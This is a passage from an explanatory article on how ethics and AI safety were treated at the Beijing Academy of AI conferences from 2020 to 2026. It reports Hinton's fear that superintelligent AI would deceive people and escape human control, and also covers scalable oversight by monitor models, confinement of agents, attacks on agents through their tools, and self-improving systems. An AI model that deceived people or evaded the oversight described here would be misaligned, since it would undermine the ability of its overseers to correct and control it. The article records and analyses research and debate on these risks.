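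The think tank also has a case library. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI for Sustainable Development Goals (AI4SDGs) Think Tank* (2023) describes a worldwide collection of AI projects and proposals that affect the goals "both positively and negatively". The directory still listed the think tank as active when it last updated the entry in April 2025. Including negative cases puts the essay's main idea into practice, because a library of only successes would encourage people to assume that any project in a good field does good. Someone still has to decide which effects are negative, and an entry on police face recognition would help show how they make that decision.

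It is unclear whether the research programme ever opened to applicants abroad, or whether poorer countries received the support Zeng wanted for them. These were the more expensive proposals. A website that lists projects may help a poor country's agriculture ministry find a useful crop model, but the ministry also needs data, computers and trained staff to run the model.

### Long-term AI risk

Long-term AI risk, meaning the dangers of AGI and superintelligence, was probably not a main subject of the forum. The forum's title no longer included the word "safety", and the one talk that certainly took place was about sustainability. Zeng's essay does not discuss AGI or superintelligence either. The long-term effects he wrote about are those of present-day technology over years, such as the effect of cameras on a child who grows up with them.

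A speaker could still have raised superintelligence, which already appeared in the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng returned to it within months of the forum. One of his slides from late 2020 shows humans becoming more like machines and machines more like humans, until both become a superintelligent, conscious form of life. In another, he associates most Western countries with the view of AI as a competitor or enemy. Zeng himself hoped for a society in which humans and AI live together in harmony.

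Zeng followed the example of the delivery riders with a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they "really desire". The planning system optimized for speed without understanding what speeding meant for a rider or what it means to kill someone. Researchers who study long-term risk worry about the same kind of error in much more capable systems, so a talk on decent work could naturally have led to that concern.

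Events on sustainable development could also include people who worked on extreme risks from AI. In December 2020, Tsinghua University scheduled a session on AI governance for the Sustainable Development Goals, with Thomas Davin of UNICEF, Zeng, and Max Tegmark as its three keynote speakers. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

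## Ethics and safety at the BAAI conferences of 2021 to 2026

The academy has held its conference around June every year since 2020, but the record of what speakers said about ethics and safety is full for some years and nearly empty for others. It is unclear whether ethics had a forum in 2021. The academy had written principles for other people's systems, but that year its own WuDao project produced a model that the academy promoted as the largest in the world, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023).

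### From principles to practice, 2022

The 2022 conference ran from 31 May to 2 June and had 26 forums, according to the Beijing municipal government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022). Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) helped organise the forum on ethics and governance, which met on 1 June. Much more is known about this forum than about its 2020 predecessor because of I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022).

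By then, speakers mostly discussed how to put existing principles into effect. Zhao Zhiyun, who headed a research centre at the science ministry, put the number of documents on AI ethics and governance at over 100. Zeng had counted at least 76 in late 2020.

Wendell Wallach, whom the academy had also invited in 2019, compared regulation in China, the United States and the European Union. China was making rules quickly and running large-scale experiments that the rest of the world could learn from. The United States had passed a law, in force since January 2021, to speed up AI research while promoting trustworthy AI. The EU had followed its data protection regulation with a proposed AI Act. Wallach thought that each approach had advantages and that none would be enough alone. The three were at different stages, however, since the AI Act was still a draft. Other countries can learn from China's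 experiments only if China publishes the results, including the failures.

Other speakers proposed more specific measures. Li Renhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted a system for evaluating AI, which he considered basic infrastructure for governance. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo and his colleague Haruka Maeda had surveyed how Japanese people felt about cases of algorithmic bias. Sakura recommended training users, as well as designers and programmers, to recognise it. Xue Lan, I-AIIG's dean, proposed early warning and control systems. Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China named controllability as one of the main challenges, the closest the forum is known to have come to discussing long-term AI risk.

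### The safety and alignment forum, 2023

A year later, extreme risk was one of the conference's main subjects. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, and in May 2023 hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The conference of 9 and 10 June had a forum on AI safety and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives 11 June as the closing date and notes the meeting's particular focus on risk and ethics. The guests included researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta.

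Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the forum by video link. He thought AGI might surpass human experts in nearly every domain within ten years, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). He said most of the world's attention was on the problems of existing AI, which he was confident people would solve. For more powerful future systems, he asked for international standards that all countries would help write, and for cooperation that would let countries verify that others were developing AI safely. He wanted China to play a key role in this, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023).

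Altman modeled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Verification is harder for AI, because nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Synced reported that Altman acknowledged this. He also asked researchers to share technical advances in safety, within the limits of intellectual property, and suggested work on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. If a model writes a million lines of code, a second model could mark the suspicious ones for a person to check, though this fails if both models have the same blind spots.

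Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, demanded more of companies like Altman's. He said that AI could greatly improve life around the world or lead to the destruction of civilisation. He asked developers to reconsider their strategies and governments to regulate AI so that it serves human interests.

Max Tegmark mainly wanted more researchers to work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Neuroscientists can measure only a limited number of brain cells at a time and must respect ethical limits, whereas researchers studying an artificial network can read and freely alter every neuron and weight (a number that sets the strength of a connection). Liu Jia had planned to draw much the same comparison in the 2020 forum on cognitive neuroscience, but Tegmark connected it with safety. He hoped that interpretability would eventually lead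 to systems that are guaranteed to be trustworthy.

That is a distant hope, because reading every weight does not explain what billions of them do together, and formal verification was still immature for large networks, as Wu, Huang and Gong had noted in 2020. Tegmark also told the conference that China was "uniquely positioned" to make AI more powerful and trustworthy and to influence its regulation. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered this part of his message at length.

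### Hinton and LeCun on control

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the closing speech. He had come to think that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had expected. He worried most that such systems would become extremely good at deceiving people, because they could then get people to act for them. He could not see how to prevent this, and knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something far more intelligent.

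Hinton saw one fairly small advantage in people building these systems, which is that the systems may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave our ancestors. He asked the young researchers in the audience to work out how people could benefit from superintelligence without losing control to it, but did not propose a treaty or a law.

He also described research on running large models with much less energy by letting each model depend on the quirks of the particular hardware it runs on. The model's knowledge then cannot be copied directly to another machine. Zeng's 2020 essay on sustainable AI had not discussed electricity, so this speech about superintelligence addressed that part of the 2020 agenda more fully than the essay had.

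Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Hinton about how soon AI would reach human-level intelligence and how dangerous it would be. He told the conference that AI was nowhere near that level, because it could not reason or plan well and knew the physical world only through text. He expected future systems to be controllable and not to want to dominate anyone, since their designers would set their goals through a cost function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is.

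LeCun's low opinion of language models now looks mistaken. His argument about control has a different weakness, which is that a designer can choose the wrong cost function, as the delivery companies in Zeng's slides did. Hinton's argument is incomplete too, because the large gaps in intelligence he had in mind are between people and animals, and people did not design the animals or choose their goals. But he conceded this himself, and uncertainty about whether control is possible is a good reason to study it before building the system.

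### What the hosts thought

Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's chair, was less alarmed than Hinton. He told Knight (2023) of *WIRED* that several Chinese scientists, including the academy's director, had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI. He said the academy had long concentrated on more immediate risks and would now do more on alignment, though he thought smarter models could make things safer.

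In his keynote, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, described ChatGPT as the start of a new industrial revolution with large effects on work and business. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) notes that he later led China's delegation to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. On the academy's behalf, Huang released the WuDao 3.0 models for anyone to download, together with FlagEval, a platform that tests models for accuracy, efficiency and robustness. Robustness matters for safety, but a model that does well on all three measures can still help someone do harm.

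Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of several scientists, including Huang. It argues that Chinese scientists' statements about extreme risk have mostly influenced opinion inside China, where these scientists are among the best-known experts on what AI will do to society. That is a reason to doubt that they talk about extreme risk mainly to persuade foreigners to slow down.

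### Red lines and a keynote, 2024 and 2025

It is unclear what the June 2024 conference included on safety. That March, the academy was a partner in a separate meeting in Beijing, the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reported that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, were among the scientists who called for "red lines" in AI development to prevent catastrophic and existential risks. The academy's new director, Wang Zhongyuan, signed the Beijing statement and another from Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

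The red lines went further than the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which had only encouraged research on superintelligence, because a red line prohibits something, although someone still has to enforce it. The term was politically safe in China by then. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang had described human control over AI as a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025).

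In February 2025 the academy joined Tsinghua and other institutions in the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test models, though some members, including the academy, did.

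Bengio and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave keynotes at the academy's conference that June. Bengio may well have spoken about extreme risk, given his part in the Beijing dialogue, but the Beijing municipal government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) does not cover his argument. It lists "sustainable development of AI" among the conference's four themes. Despite the similar wording, this theme may have little to do with the 2020 forum, since it could simply mean keeping the AI industry growing. Yin Yong, who as vice-mayor in 2020 had promised policies to speed up AI, made similar promises as mayor.

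### Agents and cyberattacks, 2026

By 2026 much of the discussion of safety concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), a month before the conference the academy and several Chinese universities and institutes released FlagSafe, a platform that brings together research on attacking models, defending them and studying how they work internally. CGTN (2026) listed AI safety among the topics of the conference, held on 12 and 13 June.

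Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the public-key cryptography that protects online communication, gave a keynote on the security of AI agents. He called for mathematical methods of making AI more reliable and for tighter confinement of agents, according to a summary in HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026). Confinement is the more practical of the two for now. An agent that books flights needs a calendar and a limited budget but not access to the company's payroll, and denying it that access limits the damage it can do even if nobody can prove how it will behave.

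Diffie was otherwise optimistic. Liu (2026) reported in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* that Diffie expected people and AI to come to understand each other better. Diffie also predicted that by 2050 or earlier machines would do everything and people would be unable to manage without them. That should worry anyone who relies on an off switch, because people will hesitate to turn off machines they cannot do without.

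A day-long session covered the dangers advanced AI poses to cybersecurity. *WIRED*'s *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* (2026) described new kinds of flaws in AI-written code, attacks on agents through the tools they use, and automated ways of tricking people. Stephen Casper of MIT, who had addressed the conference by video, told the magazine afterwards that the United States and China should cooperate on AI risks as the Americans and Soviets had on nuclear ones. Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected attackers to have the advantage at first and defenders to regain it later. He thought countries could agree on safety standards without revealing sensitive details of their operations.

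Open models make this harder because anyone can download one and use it to look for weaknesses in software, and its developer cannot take it back. The academy has released more than 200 open models, according to its press release in Barchart (2026).

The programme also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves repeatedly. A panel that included the academy's president, Wang, agreed that self-evolving AI might drive the field's next advances, seven years after Li Meng warned against fearing strong AI too soon. It is unclear whether the panel discussed how people would keep control of such a system, which could become much better at pursuing the wrong goal. Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Sutton, warned in his keynote about giving learning systems the wrong reward, according to HyperAI Super Neural.

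### Zeng's later work

Zeng is not among the known speakers on ethics or safety at these later conferences, although he had become much more concerned with long-term AI risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) cited one of his speeches as evidence that some members of China's elite worried about catastrophic risks.

Zeng became founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and founding director of a Center for Long-term AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. He also directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment" (aligning systems more intelligent than people) and joined the UN's high-level advisory body on AI. The profile lists no current post at BAAI. Zeng took up extreme risk without giving up his earlier interests, as he has kept his network on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals.

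### Continuity and influence

The table compares what is known of each year's conference. The March 2024 dialogue is left out because it was a separate event.

| Year | Did speakers name extreme risk? | Did technical safety have its own forum? | Main speakers on ethics or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not in any known talk | No, but it shared a closing session with privacy and interpretability | Lütge |
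| 2021 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2022 | Not in the ethics forum, as far as is known | Unclear | Wallach, Zhao, Chen, Sakura, Li, Xue |
| 2023 | Yes, prominently | Yes, on safety and alignment | Altman, Russell, Tegmark, Hinton |
| 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably Bengio |
| 2026 | Unclear | Yes, at least a day-long session on cybersecurity | Diffie, Casper |

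The academy kept returning to these subjects, but this does not show that the 2020 forum caused the later ones. The 2020 forum did not start the series, since the 2019 conference already had a forum on ethics, safety and governance. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Those scientists could have prompted both the early and later forums, which would then resemble each other even if none had influenced the next.

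Singer and colleagues also credit the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit with making safety a legitimate concern in China. But neither event can explain why the academy held a safety forum in June 2023. The statement came out only days before the conference, when the organisers must already have invited most of the speakers, and the summit did not take place until November. ChatGPT, released the previous year, is a more likely cause.

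The 2020 forum may have helped in a smaller way, by keeping the academy in touch with foreign researchers during the pandemic, but there is little evidence even for this. Wallach's connection with the academy went back to 2019, and Tegmark's known link with Zeng before 2023 is a session that Tsinghua, not the academy, scheduled in December 2020.
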